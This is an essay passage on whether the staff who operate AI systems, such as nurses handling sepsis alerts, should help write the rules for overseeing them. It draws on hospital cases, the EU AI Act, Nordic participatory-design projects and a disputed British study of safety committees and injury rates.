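# Should the people who operate AI systems help write their oversight rules?

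## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A hospital or an airline that uses AI can leave this to its staff's judgment, or it can write rules that specify who looks at the output, when they must act on it or overrule it, and what they must record. The people who must follow these rules are obvious candidates to help write them, because they see the system fail. But they also have a personal stake in what the rules require, because every check adds to their work.

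A few years ago an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for speed, so the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working well, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts the episode and reports that the hospital declined to comment on a specific case and described AI as a support for its staff's judgement.

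Hart believes the refusal averted a life-threatening complication. That doesn't mean nurses should be free to dismiss such alerts. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median wait for a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than when they confirmed it later, dismissed it or never dealt with it. A good protocol has to work for patients the standard response would harm as well as those it would save. The question is whether nurses like Hart should help write it, and whether patients would be safer if they did.

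### Operators, companies and rules

An operator is a person whose job is to run an AI system, supervise it or act on its output. Hart is one, and so is a radiologist who reads scans with a tool that highlights suspect regions. The operating company is the organisation that builds or deploys the system and employs the operators. It can be a public body, such as a public hospital.

Statutes often define "operator" differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, so in a hospital the operator is the hospital, not the nurse. Similarly, in the text of American mining law that OpenJurist reproduces, the operator of a mine is its owner, its lessee or whoever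 else controls or supervises it, along with independent contractors working there, but not the miners. A statement that "operators were consulted" could therefore refer to the organisation responsible for a system or to the workers who use it.

The difference between staff and companies matters because they have different reasons to bend a rule. Staff mostly want to avoid effort and interruption, while companies want to avoid cost, delay and liability. Companies also already write the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise the work as they see fit. (These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, after an amendment summarised in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.) So in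 most workplaces the open question is whether staff should join the company in writing the rules.

An oversight rule is a written procedure that sets out who checks an AI system, what they check, when they must intervene and what they record. It can be very short. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs ward nurses who receive an alert to notify the provider (the responsible clinician) to receive direction, and to document the notification. That alert uses fixed criteria rather than a model trained on data, but a rule for an AI alert can look the same.

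Staff and management sometimes disagree about what the rule is. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that went against her judgement. She understood that an override needed a doctor's approval and that she risked discipline if she was wrong. The test came back negative. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, UC Davis replied that the blood draw was recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes other hospitals that expect nurses to work with untested tools and give no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

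### Four degrees of say

Having a hand in the rules can mean anything from reading a notice to holding a veto. It helps to separate four degrees.

Information means being told. For example, Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. That requirement doesn't give workers a right to respond.

An EU directive of 2002, in the version on EUR-Lex (2015), defines consultation as an exchange of views and the establishment of dialogue between employer and employees' representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* explains that the AI Act leaves duties to consult in force for decisions to use AI. In the United States, Beebe's hospital, UC Davis Health, introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and sends alerts, in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe, who is also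 a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to demand a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout. The discussion took place, and the hospital went ahead with the device.

With joint decision, nothing happens until both sides agree. Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (2026) reports that New York City nurses negotiated safeguards against AI into their contracts after a strike in early 2026. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have since done something similar. An employer cannot quietly drop a clause it has signed. But such clauses may protect jobs as much as patients, so workers can have a strong say over AI without having a strong say over its oversight.

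Delegation is the strongest form of participation. Operators decide on behalf of the management or regulator that would otherwise write the rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sketches a radiology department in which a governance committee restricts an AI tool to certain patient groups. This would be delegation if the radiologists who use the tool sat on that committee and management left the decision to them.

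The four degrees condense the eight-rung ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. AI projects seldom get far up the ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts users at the informing or consultation rungs at best. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 AI projects that described themselves as participatory, of which three involved the people concerned throughout and ten involved them in deciding what the AI was for. People higher up also don't always notice when others have little say. In the Elsevier survey behind *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), 41% of nurses said that decisions about AI rarely or never reflect their views, but only 19% of physicians thought this was true of nurses.

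### How a say could help

The most familiar argument is that operators know how the work is really done. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise says that a nursing informatics specialist can explain how an alert travels through the record system, but it takes a triage nurse to explain what happens when it arrives in the middle of assessing a patient. Duke University's hospital learned something similar with Sepsis Watch, an earlier alert system. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* recounts that nurses ran into trouble when they followed the system's protocol, which told them to call an emergency doctor at once about any high-risk patient. However, an outside researcher documented this by spending days shadowing and interviewing the staff, which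 weakens the argument a little. If operators contribute only knowledge, a company can collect it by asking and watching them, without giving them any power.

Willingness to follow the rule is harder to get that way. People who dislike a system imposed on them can pretend to obey it, and *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on warehouse workers who do this by gaming the metrics. Operators may follow a rule more honestly if they helped write it. The evidence for this in AI is indirect. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review, reports a study of factories in which workers' sense that they could influence AI-mediated decisions was the strongest predictor of wellbeing and of continued engagement with the tools. But continued engagement does not show that workers check the tools carefully, and a worker who likes a tool may check it less.

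Participation may also reveal faults early. At the BioButton discussion, nurses asked how the sensor would perform on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. Leaders had told them it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe pointed out that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, and that the sensor could not detect early signs such as slurred speech. She raised this before any patient depended on the device. She also felt that managers took the questions as resistance to technology, a reaction that is likely to discourage nurses from asking again.

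### How a say could do harm

Operators who help write an oversight rule may trim it to save themselves effort. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from the hospital's central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, Scientific American reports. (Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.) Nurses who rewrote that policy would surely want fewer checks. They might be right, since each pointless check takes a nurse away from a patient already known to be at high risk, but they might also cut the check that would have caught the next real emergency. Both changes would look the same in the written policy, so distinguishing them requires a count of missed cases.

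Employers can do the same damage by putting pressure on the operators who help write the rules. In The Markup's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser advice nurses said that management routinely criticizes nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call with a patient. Staff under that kind of time pressure will find it hard to argue for a slow check, and having their names on the rule then makes the company's preference look more respectable. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output among the things that undermine oversight.

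Some errors are also invisible to every operator. A nurse sees one patient at a time, so if a tool misses slightly more cases in one ethnic group, or slowly gets worse, the problem may show up only in the totals. People are also poor at long spells of passive monitoring, and a group that the American Nurses Association convened in April 2026 worried that overreliance on AI could erode clinical judgement. Adding more operators to the committee does not help it find problems that all of them miss.

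### An invented example

These effects work against each other. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a year. The share of errors that staff catch is the share the check finds when they do it, multiplied by how often they do it.

| Rule (all figures invented) | Errors found when followed | How often followed | Errors caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by management alone | 90% | 50% | 45% |
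| Co-written with operators | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Co-written, then trimmed too far | 45% | 95% | 43% |

The co-written rule is a weaker check as written, but it catches 180 more errors than management's. The trimmed rule has the highest compliance of the three but catches the fewest errors, so a company that tracked only compliance would pick the worst rule. At 90% compliance, a co-written rule catches more errors than management's as long as it finds more than half of them when followed.

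But management could also reach 63% by keeping the strict rule and getting staff to follow it 70% of the time, perhaps by giving them more time for it. Participation has to beat that option too. These figures also depend on staff skipping checks at random. If they skip them mainly on hectic shifts, when errors are more common, a strict rule followed half the time catches fewer than 45% of errors.

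### Reading the evidence

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the most convincing evidence would compare harm in workplaces where operators helped write the rules with harm in similar workplaces where they did not. Happier staff or wider use of a tool would not answer the question. Four problems make such a comparison difficult.

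Capture means bending a rule, or its enforcement, towards the interests of those it should restrain. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that participatory arrangements without enforceable authority are open to capture. One proposed remedy is tripartism, which gives a third party, such as a union, the means to check both the regulator and those it regulates.

Third-party harm is harm to people other than the operators, such as patients or passengers. A miner who weakens a safety rule endangers himself and his workmates, while a nurse who does so endangers a patient. Good results from letting miners help write their rules may therefore not carry over to nurses.

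A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them, not from what happened afterwards. In the TREWS study, doctors may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients might have got antibiotics sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Similarly, hospitals that invite nurses to write rules may already be better run.

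Reporting bias arises when some workplaces record a larger share of their incidents than others. Staff with real influence over the rules may report more faults, which would make their workplace look more dangerous than one where nobody reports them.

Five questions help to sort the cases:

1. Who bears the harm if the rule fails: the operators, or somebody else?
2. What degree of say did the operators have?
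3. Who could refuse, and make the refusal stick?
4. Who checked the result independently of both staff and company?
5. What did anyone measure: harm, or only compliance, satisfaction or use?

In the BioButton pilot at UC Davis, patients bore the risk, and the hospital consulted the nurses but kept the decision. After about a year the hospital, judging its own pilot, dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The nurses' doubts about the device proved sound. But this single case cannot show whether voicing those doubts made any patient safer, because the hospital did not compare a ward where nurses had spoken up with one where they had not.

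## Nordic unions and the design of workplace computers from 1970

The nurses at UC Davis got their discussion about the BioButton because their union's contract entitled them to one. Norwegian metalworkers won comparable rights over computers in the mid-1970s. The research behind those rights also started participatory design, the practice of designing workplace technology with the people who will use it. That research predates AI oversight rules, but the conflict looks similar. Management was bringing in systems that would direct skilled people's work, and those people wanted a say in them.

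### The metalworkers investigate

In 1970 the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to look at new technology from the workers' point of view. The union commissioned Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist already known for co-developing Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. According to Nygaard and Olav Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, the project was the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without the employers taking part.

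Work began in January 1971 on a conventional plan. Two researchers and two union officials would study a few computer systems for planning and controlling production, survey the union's goals and draw up demands. Local union clubs at four workplaces would serve as reference groups. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, explains that the plan failed because it copied the kind of study that consultants do for managers. Managers had discussed planning systems for decades and knew what they wanted from one, but the unions had no settled goals yet, so their people could not apply the findings in the factories.

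The project group then reversed the roles, so that the local clubs chose the problems and the researchers assisted them. At each workplace, union members formed investigation groups that met at least twice a week for two or three hours, with homework in between. They started from a problem every worker knew and looked for the technical knowledge needed to solve it. One group evaluated the company's planning systems, including one still under development. Others examined how workers had fared in the planning of a new plant, proposed a reorganisation of an assembly line, and drafted a policy programme for their club.

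The best-known result was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. A local club signed the first at the beginning of 1974, and the national federations of unions and employers signed a central one in April 1975. Management now had to inform shop stewards about computer systems in language non-specialists could understand, and early enough for them to respond before decisions took effect. It also had to give them access to all hardware and software documentation. Workers elected "data shop stewards" to use these rights. This was consultation with unusually good access to information, but the passage Ehn quotes gave the stewards no veto.

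Part of the agreement soon became law. Section 12 of the Working Environment Act, in force from 1977, dealt with how employers arrange work, and its third paragraph covered systems for planning and carrying it out. The Norwegian labour inspectorate's guide to the section (Arbeidstilsynet, 1997) traces much of that paragraph to the data agreement and notes that the law also covers systems without computers. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) traces the Act as a whole to an earlier joint programme of the union and employer federations. The duty survives in section 4-2 of the current law, the *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (Lovdata, 2005). Employers must keep employees and their representatives informed about such systems and train them to understand the systems, and the employees and representatives "shall take part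 in designing them".

This seems to cover an oversight rule for AI, because Arbeidstilsynet counts any set of rules and routines laid down in advance for planning and steering work, including routines for checking on workers. A written procedure for handling a sepsis alert fits that description. Under the guide, elected representatives should normally take part by joining a project group from the start and helping to set its goals, and the employer pays for their training. But the paragraph does not settle who decides if the two sides disagree, whereas German works councils can refuse consent to some systems.

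### A locomotive repair shop in Örebro

The Swedish project DEMOS, which began in 1975 and lasted four years, ran into that gap. Its researchers worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn, who took part, describes the repair shop in most detail.

In 1974 the State Railways told the union that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed repair workers, broke their jobs into small steps and matched each step to a standard time in a database. The computer could then issue instructions as detailed as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin.

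After two years the union was unhappy with how little influence it had and turned to DEMOS. At first it wanted experts only to check the timings. The union and the researchers then agreed that the timings mattered much less than the prospect of a system that took the skill out of repair work. In March 1976 the union formed its own investigation group of 14, separate from management's. Meanwhile, the union's representatives in the official project groups were making no progress. Management and its consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR under cover of technical discussion, and the basic question of how to plan the work never reached the agenda.

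The union then demanded a halt until the two sides reached an agreement on the system's design and use, and the central union backed the demand. Management officially accepted. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, proposed that all workers learn the whole repair cycle and that teams plan their own work. The repair workers did most of the design, and a technical specialist who reviewed it made only minor adjustments.

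Workers from the same shop were in both sets of groups, but the results were very different. In between, the union had done its own analysis and shown that it could delay the project. Ehn considers this independent process of building knowledge the most important condition for union participation in design. The union's ability to delay the project rested more on its strength than on law. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, required employers to negotiate before major changes but let them decide alone if the talks failed.

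The long-term effect of this is uncertain because the DEMOS team did not evaluate it. A 1988 report cited by Ehn attributes the change to the union's perspective, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. But the shop also had a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

### Cardboard printers and tacit skill

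After these early projects, the researchers sensed that bargaining had limits. Unions were choosing among systems that vendors had already built, and few of those left room for skilled work. UTOPIA, begun in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, aimed to design an alternative. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues (2000), in *Co-operative Design*, recall that five union members worked on it with researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus. The group concentrated on image processing and page make-up, which means arranging text, headlines and pictures on a newspaper page. At the time, typographers did make-up by hand, with a knife and pasted paper.

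The researchers began as system designers usually did, with interviews and diagrams of information flows, but this went badly. A typographer could name the tools and list the steps in order: put the body text at the bottom of its area, adjust it to the line, then fetch the headline. Designers could not learn from this how to handle the knife or what makes a page look balanced. Typographers know much of their craft without being able to put it into words. Ehn explains this with a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may be unable to describe it.

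Designers and typographers then began to learn each other's trades by visiting newspapers, vendors and research laboratories together. The designers learned some page make-up, and the typographers learned what computers could and couldn't do, which they needed to know to make sensible requests.

Then they built a pretend workplace with wooden mice, paper menus and slides that simulated what the screen would show during an operation. One empty cardboard box was labeled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could picture what they would do with a new one.

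Finally, a typographer sat down at the mock-up and made up a page as if the equipment worked. This brought out details that the interviews had missed. The typographer could explain that the screen had to be bigger to show a full spread, and could crop a picture to show what cropping involved. The exercise also showed that one version of the design allowed a well-balanced page and another did not. The designers could build technical limits into the mock-up instead of lecturing about them. The group tested some tools as prototypes on a graphic workstation and used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing up the work.

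This is good evidence that skilled workers know things an interviewer won't learn by asking. It also partly answers the objection that a company could learn the same things by watching them, since nobody can watch people use a system that does not exist yet. But a company can hold mock-up sessions and still keep every decision for itself. Some recent workshops on AI apply the method to oversight, where it has another limit. The typographers showed how to do good work with a tool that did what they wanted, so to find out how a nurse would recognise a false alert, designers would have to put false alerts into the simulation.

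### What UTOPIA left behind

The group turned its findings into a requirements specification. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, based a pilot system called TIPS largely on it, and several newspapers tried it out. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet used the image system in production. Liber ran short of capital before finishing the product and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude that nobody ever took the application into use, presumably meaning beyond the test sites.

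Ehn blames the limited resources of small countries, not the design model. That's plausible, since good products do fail for lack of money. It also means the typographers' design was never tested against competing products over years of ordinary use.

Lundin (2011) reports in *Designing Democracy* that UTOPIA published a specification in 1983 of what workers should demand of new technology, and that unions used it in collective and local negotiations. About 50,000 union members received the project's final newsletter. Looking back, Bødker and colleagues rate the knowledge of what to demand and the design method above the tool itself.

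### Better tools or more power

The tradition always aimed both to build better tools by using what workers know and to give workers more power over their workplace. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) lists four measures of participation, proposed by Tom Erickson of Apple, that help to separate the two aims: how directly users deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they help to design, and how much control they have over the decisions. A project can score high on the first three and still give users no control over the decisions.

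Florence, a Norwegian project with hospital nurses from 1984 to 1987, came close to that pattern. Its researchers built two prototypes and a pilot system around the nurses' professional language and skills. The hospital kept using the pilot after the project formally ended, which was a success by the standards of the field. Yet Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked on Florence, conclude that it did not support workplace democracy, because it dealt with one profession's tasks and not with how the whole workplace made decisions. The earlier metalworkers' project, by contrast, produced rights and training but no new machine.

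Oversight rules need both operators' knowledge, to spot unworkable checks, and operators' power, to insist on checks that cost the employer money. The risk that staff would use that power to cut back checks rarely arose in the Nordic projects, because the workers were mostly bargaining over their own skill, strain and jobs.

### What anyone measured

The published accounts of the metalworkers' project, DEMOS and UTOPIA do not measure safety. They contain no before-and-after counts of injuries, accidents or errors, and no comparison with similar workplaces that lacked participation. This is unfortunate in the case of the Örebro shop, where poor repairs could have endangered train passengers and engine faults could have been counted. It is therefore unclear from these projects whether participation made work safer or more dangerous.

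Bødker and colleagues, who took part in the projects of the early 1980s, report that these changed neither production nor productivity and did not really make the work more "rewarding". Unions did come to understand the technology better, and laws and agreements changed. By 2000, production had moved in the direction the workers had once asked for, productivity had risen, and top managers favoured the change, but the unions had become weaker. Employers may have made these changes out of self-interest after union rights had failed to bring them about, though Bødker and colleagues leave the explanation open.

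Lundin repeats a more favourable observation from 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA may have helped, but the work of five union members in a laboratory was probably not the main cause, since Sweden also differed from Britain and the United States in its unions, its labour law and much else.

Arbeidstilsynet's guide to section 12 recommends another test, the workers' own assessment of whether a change has worked. This makes sense for monotony and strain, which the workers themselves suffer, but it would be a poor test of a rule meant to protect patients.

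### Objections from inside the tradition

Much of the sharpest criticism comes from people who ran these projects, and their first worry is how much the projects depended on their time and place. Lundin thinks UTOPIA would probably not have happened without a network of friendly public bodies, and a wage tax on all employers paid for the research centre that housed it. Ehn concedes that ordinary companies did not offer the conditions for such a process, even in Scandinavia.

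Kuhn and Winograd respond that the principles apply in any workplace, whatever the relations between workers and management, and that some of them were becoming standard practice in the software industry. They are right about the tools, but their response doesn't resolve the question of power. Bødker and colleagues describe how TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, began certifying computer equipment. By 2000, more than 100 million people around the world were using computers or screens with its label, and most didn't know a union was behind it. A union can apparently influence technology far beyond its own membership if buyers care about its standard.

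The projects were also small. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue in response that local work is effective when it belongs to a wider strategy. The metalworkers had groups in only four workplaces, but their work contributed to a national agreement and, through it, to law. Later projects refined the methods for designing with users but, in Bjerknes and Bratteteig's view, lost sight of the larger organisation in which managers use their power. Lack of time and interest also made it hard for projects to grow. In a later project at a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, participants sometimes struggled to get relief from their normal workload. Ehn admits that most users found design work boring, and that some dropped out as a result. Any hospital that wants nurses on a rule-writing committee will face both problems.

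A more awkward criticism of UTOPIA is that it helped one group of workers at the expense of another. Newspapers employed perforator typists, mostly women, to key in text that journalists had written on typewriters, a job that would disappear once journalists had computers. Two researchers in the project discussed how the typists might take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements UTOPIA approved, and they place the project in a long history of printing unions protecting their own trade against women and unskilled men. Ehn argues that some arrangements would have harmed no group, and that the most likely obstacle was the unions' failure to cooperate. Either way, UTOPIA did not give all the affected workers a say. Similarly, if radiologists alone helped write the rule for a scan-reading tool, they could pass the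 most tedious checks to the technicians who take the scans.

Participation can also be merely for show. The clearest example is the ISA-KLAR project groups, which union representatives attended while the real decisions happened elsewhere. This can happen without anyone being cynical. Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that if an organisation is unwilling to carry out what users have designed, the exercise is a nice experiment for those involved, but its democratic promise is an "illusion". Bødker and colleagues say that most developers now at least say they support involving users early, and mostly blame lack of time and insight when it doesn't happen. They also admit that they sometimes let a friendly atmosphere distract them from questions of power. Their predecessors' remedy was to have the union investigate separately and to negotiate, before a project starts, what the participants may decide.

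### Participation-washing in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have revived this last complaint under the name "participation-washing", a term from Sloane and colleagues' *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the charge that participatory methods can benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions that were never democratic.

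Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Training a model on people's data without their consent or pay is an example of work, and a one-off focus group about users' preferences is an example of consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide whether to build the model. By these definitions, a nurse whose overridden alerts become training data participates in the AI system only through unpaid work.

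Despite their critique, Sloane and colleagues support participation. They want designers to recognise it as work, fit consultation to its context and make long-term commitments. They also call for a database of participation failures. This would fill a gap, because much of what is known about participatory projects, including the Nordic ones, comes from the people who ran them.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects that have a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. User testing alone did not qualify. Participation was most common in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), and rare in training models (16) and developing them (9). Many projects are counted under more than one stage. Only three projects counted as co-governance.

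This looks more encouraging than the earlier review of 80 self-described participatory projects, few of which let people help decide what the AI was for. Much of the difference is probably because Mushkani required evidence of influence and included many initiatives that communities led themselves.

The figure for governance matters most here because oversight rules fall under that category, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. Projects classed as participatory governance or public consultation make up 28 of the 131 entries and 9 of the 24 that Mushkani marked as borderline. Mushkani also warns that the catalogue is incomplete. It draws on public documents, found mainly through English and German searches, and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, so it provides little evidence about relations between private employers and their staff.

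Other recent work suggests that the old imbalance between the two aims persists. Many of the nine projects that *The Right to AI* examines put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power, and people who were consulted late often felt that the consultation was a token gesture. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) likewise finds most participatory efforts limited in scope, although it cites studies suggesting that frontline users can uncover risks that developers would miss. One of the nine projects brought patients, clinicians and ethicists together to look for bias in diagnostic tools. Its listed results include reduced diagnostic bias, which is closer to a safety outcome for patients than anything the Nordic projects recorded.

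## British safety representatives and the claim of half the injuries

The Nordic projects left no injury counts, but Britain has some. Unions there have had a legal right to appoint safety representatives since 1978, and a 1990 national survey collected data on how workplaces handled health and safety and how many injuries they had. Researchers estimated from the survey that workplaces with union safety committees had half as many injuries as those where management decided alone. Regulators and unions quoted this figure for years, but it has not held up. It would have been strong evidence for letting people bound by safety rules help shape them, and a weaker version of the claim may still be true.

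### What the 1977 regulations allow

A safety representative is a worker who acts for colleagues on health and safety. Parliament created the role in 1974 after decades of union campaigning. Opponents had warned that representatives would behave irresponsibly and damage their employers' business. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) saw no evidence in nearly thirty years that this had happened. Their report, *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, was written for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

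Under *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, which took effect in October 1978, only a union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives. The union chooses them from among the employees and, where practicable, picks people with at least two years in the job or in similar work.

Representatives look into hazards, the causes of accidents and complaints from colleagues, and take these up with the employer. They may inspect the workplace every three months if they give written notice, and sooner if working conditions change substantially, for instance because of new machinery. They may also inspect after a serious accident, or after any injury that keeps someone off work for more than three days. The employer must give them facilities to talk to employees in private, let them copy most of the documents that safety law requires it to keep, and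 pay for the time they spend on these duties and on training. If at least two representatives ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must set one up within three months.

All this amounts to consultation, backed by unusually strong rights to information. Since 1993 employers have also had to consult representatives in good time, starting at the planning stage, about how new technology will affect employees' health and safety. The duty concerns employees' own safety, so it would cover an AI system that sets the pace of work in a warehouse but not a diagnostic tool whose errors harm only patients.

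British safety representatives cannot veto anything. In *The Union Effect*, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, complains that an employer can legally ignore any question a representative raises. Representatives in Sweden can stop dangerous work, and those in some Australian states can issue provisional improvement notices. Walters and colleagues cite reviews concluding that representatives abroad use such powers responsibly.

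Workplaces without a recognised union have had weaker rules since 1996. Employers there must also consult, but they can consult employees directly, without any representatives. In a survey for the HSE, 93% of employers said they consulted employees directly about health and safety, but only 53% of employees agreed.

### Where the figure comes from

The claim goes back to *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used data on 432 private manufacturing sites from the 1990 survey. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) describe that analysis and try to repeat it in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*.

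Reilly and colleagues sorted the sites into eight arrangements. Six included a committee, which dealt either with health and safety alone or with other matters too, and unions had chosen all, some or none of its worker members. The other two were a worker representative without a committee, and management acting alone. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare injury rates between the arrangements, controlling for each site's size, industry, region and shares of manual workers, women and union members.

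The model estimated 10.6 injuries a year per 1,000 workers where management acted alone, and 5.7 fewer (a 54% reduction) at sites with a safety committee whose worker members all came from the unions.

Even at face value, this is odd support for unions. Safety committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well, with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000 than workplaces where management acted alone. Committees with some union-chosen members had only 3.4 fewer, and that difference could have been due to chance. Reilly and colleagues concluded from this that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces too. Of the seven arrangements that gave workers some part in safety, only three differed significantly from management acting alone, and one of those covered only 13 sites.

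Official bodies cited the study less carefully. In 1999 the Health and Safety Commission, which then set safety policy, cited it for "over 50% fewer injuries" than in workplaces with no consultation. That was roughly what the model had estimated for one arrangement. By 2003 the Commission was claiming that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% below the average, rather than below the rate in workplaces with no consultation. The average in manufacturing was 5.3, so the 4.9 that Reilly and colleagues estimated for all-union committees was about 8% below it.

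The study also influenced the 1996 rules for workplaces without unions. Officials costing those rules used the study's estimate that sites with a representative but no committee had 33% fewer injuries, although that difference was not statistically significant. They assumed that talking to employees directly, without a representative, would work as well.

### The attempt to repeat it

Nichols and colleagues went back to the same survey and rebuilt the sample as closely as the published description allowed. They ended up with 436 sites, and their averages closely matched the original ones for seven of the eight arrangements. The results did not match. This table compares the main ones:

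| How the site dealt with safety | Sites in the 1995 study | Injuries per 1,000, Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000, Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee, all worker members chosen by unions | 114 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, some chosen by unions | 100 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, none chosen by unions | 61 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Management alone | 67 | 10.6 | 5.1 |

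Neither of the two key differences was still significant. Most of the other joint arrangements were also between 4.1 and 4.8. One of these figures, 4.4 for sites with a representative but no committee, may be an error, since the paper's coefficient implies about 5.9. Only one joint arrangement, at 2.8, still differed significantly from management alone, and its figure was based on 12 sites.

The two teams estimate nearly the same injury rate for sites with all-union committees, but they disagree about sites where management acted alone. Reilly and colleagues put the rate at those sites at twice the manufacturing average, while Nichols and colleagues put it slightly below average. So the claim that union committees halve injuries depends mostly on Reilly and colleagues' very high estimate for 67 sites that had no committee.

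Nichols and colleagues blame the number of variables. The original model had 42, including 19 industries and 11 regions, for 432 sites. Some groups are therefore tiny, and injuries are rare enough that chance can greatly affect a small group's rate. If 13 factories employ 250 people each and their true rate is 5 injuries per 1,000 people a year, they should have about 16 injuries a year. But chance could easily produce 9 or 24, so their measured rate could be anything from about 3 to 7.

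Estimates for larger groups are also less reliable, because the model has to separate the effect of a committee from the effects of everything that goes with it. With 19 industries and 11 regions there are 209 combinations, and the 67 management-only sites must have covered less than a third of them. For the rest, the model assumes that the effects of industry and region add up. Union-chosen committees also tend to be found where many workers are union members, so it is hard to separate the effect of the committee from that of membership. As a result, a few sites more or less can change the answer. For example, the estimated injury rate for makers of office machinery was 11.3 in the original sample, which had 18 of them, and 1.5 in the replication, which had 6.

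### Simpler models and a second survey

Nichols and colleagues then reduced the number of variables by merging the industries into three groups and all the joint arrangements into one. The 1990 data now gave 3.4 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 2.9 with a joint arrangement, a reduction of 15%. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The next survey, from 1998, was less encouraging. It counted more kinds of injury, so all the rates were higher, and only 288 manufacturing sites could be used in the analysis. When Nichols and colleagues analysed the eight arrangements separately, four of the seven joint ones looked more dangerous than management acting alone. When they merged the arrangements, sites with joint ones had 0.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 than sites under management alone, where the rate was 16.3. That difference could easily be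 due to chance.

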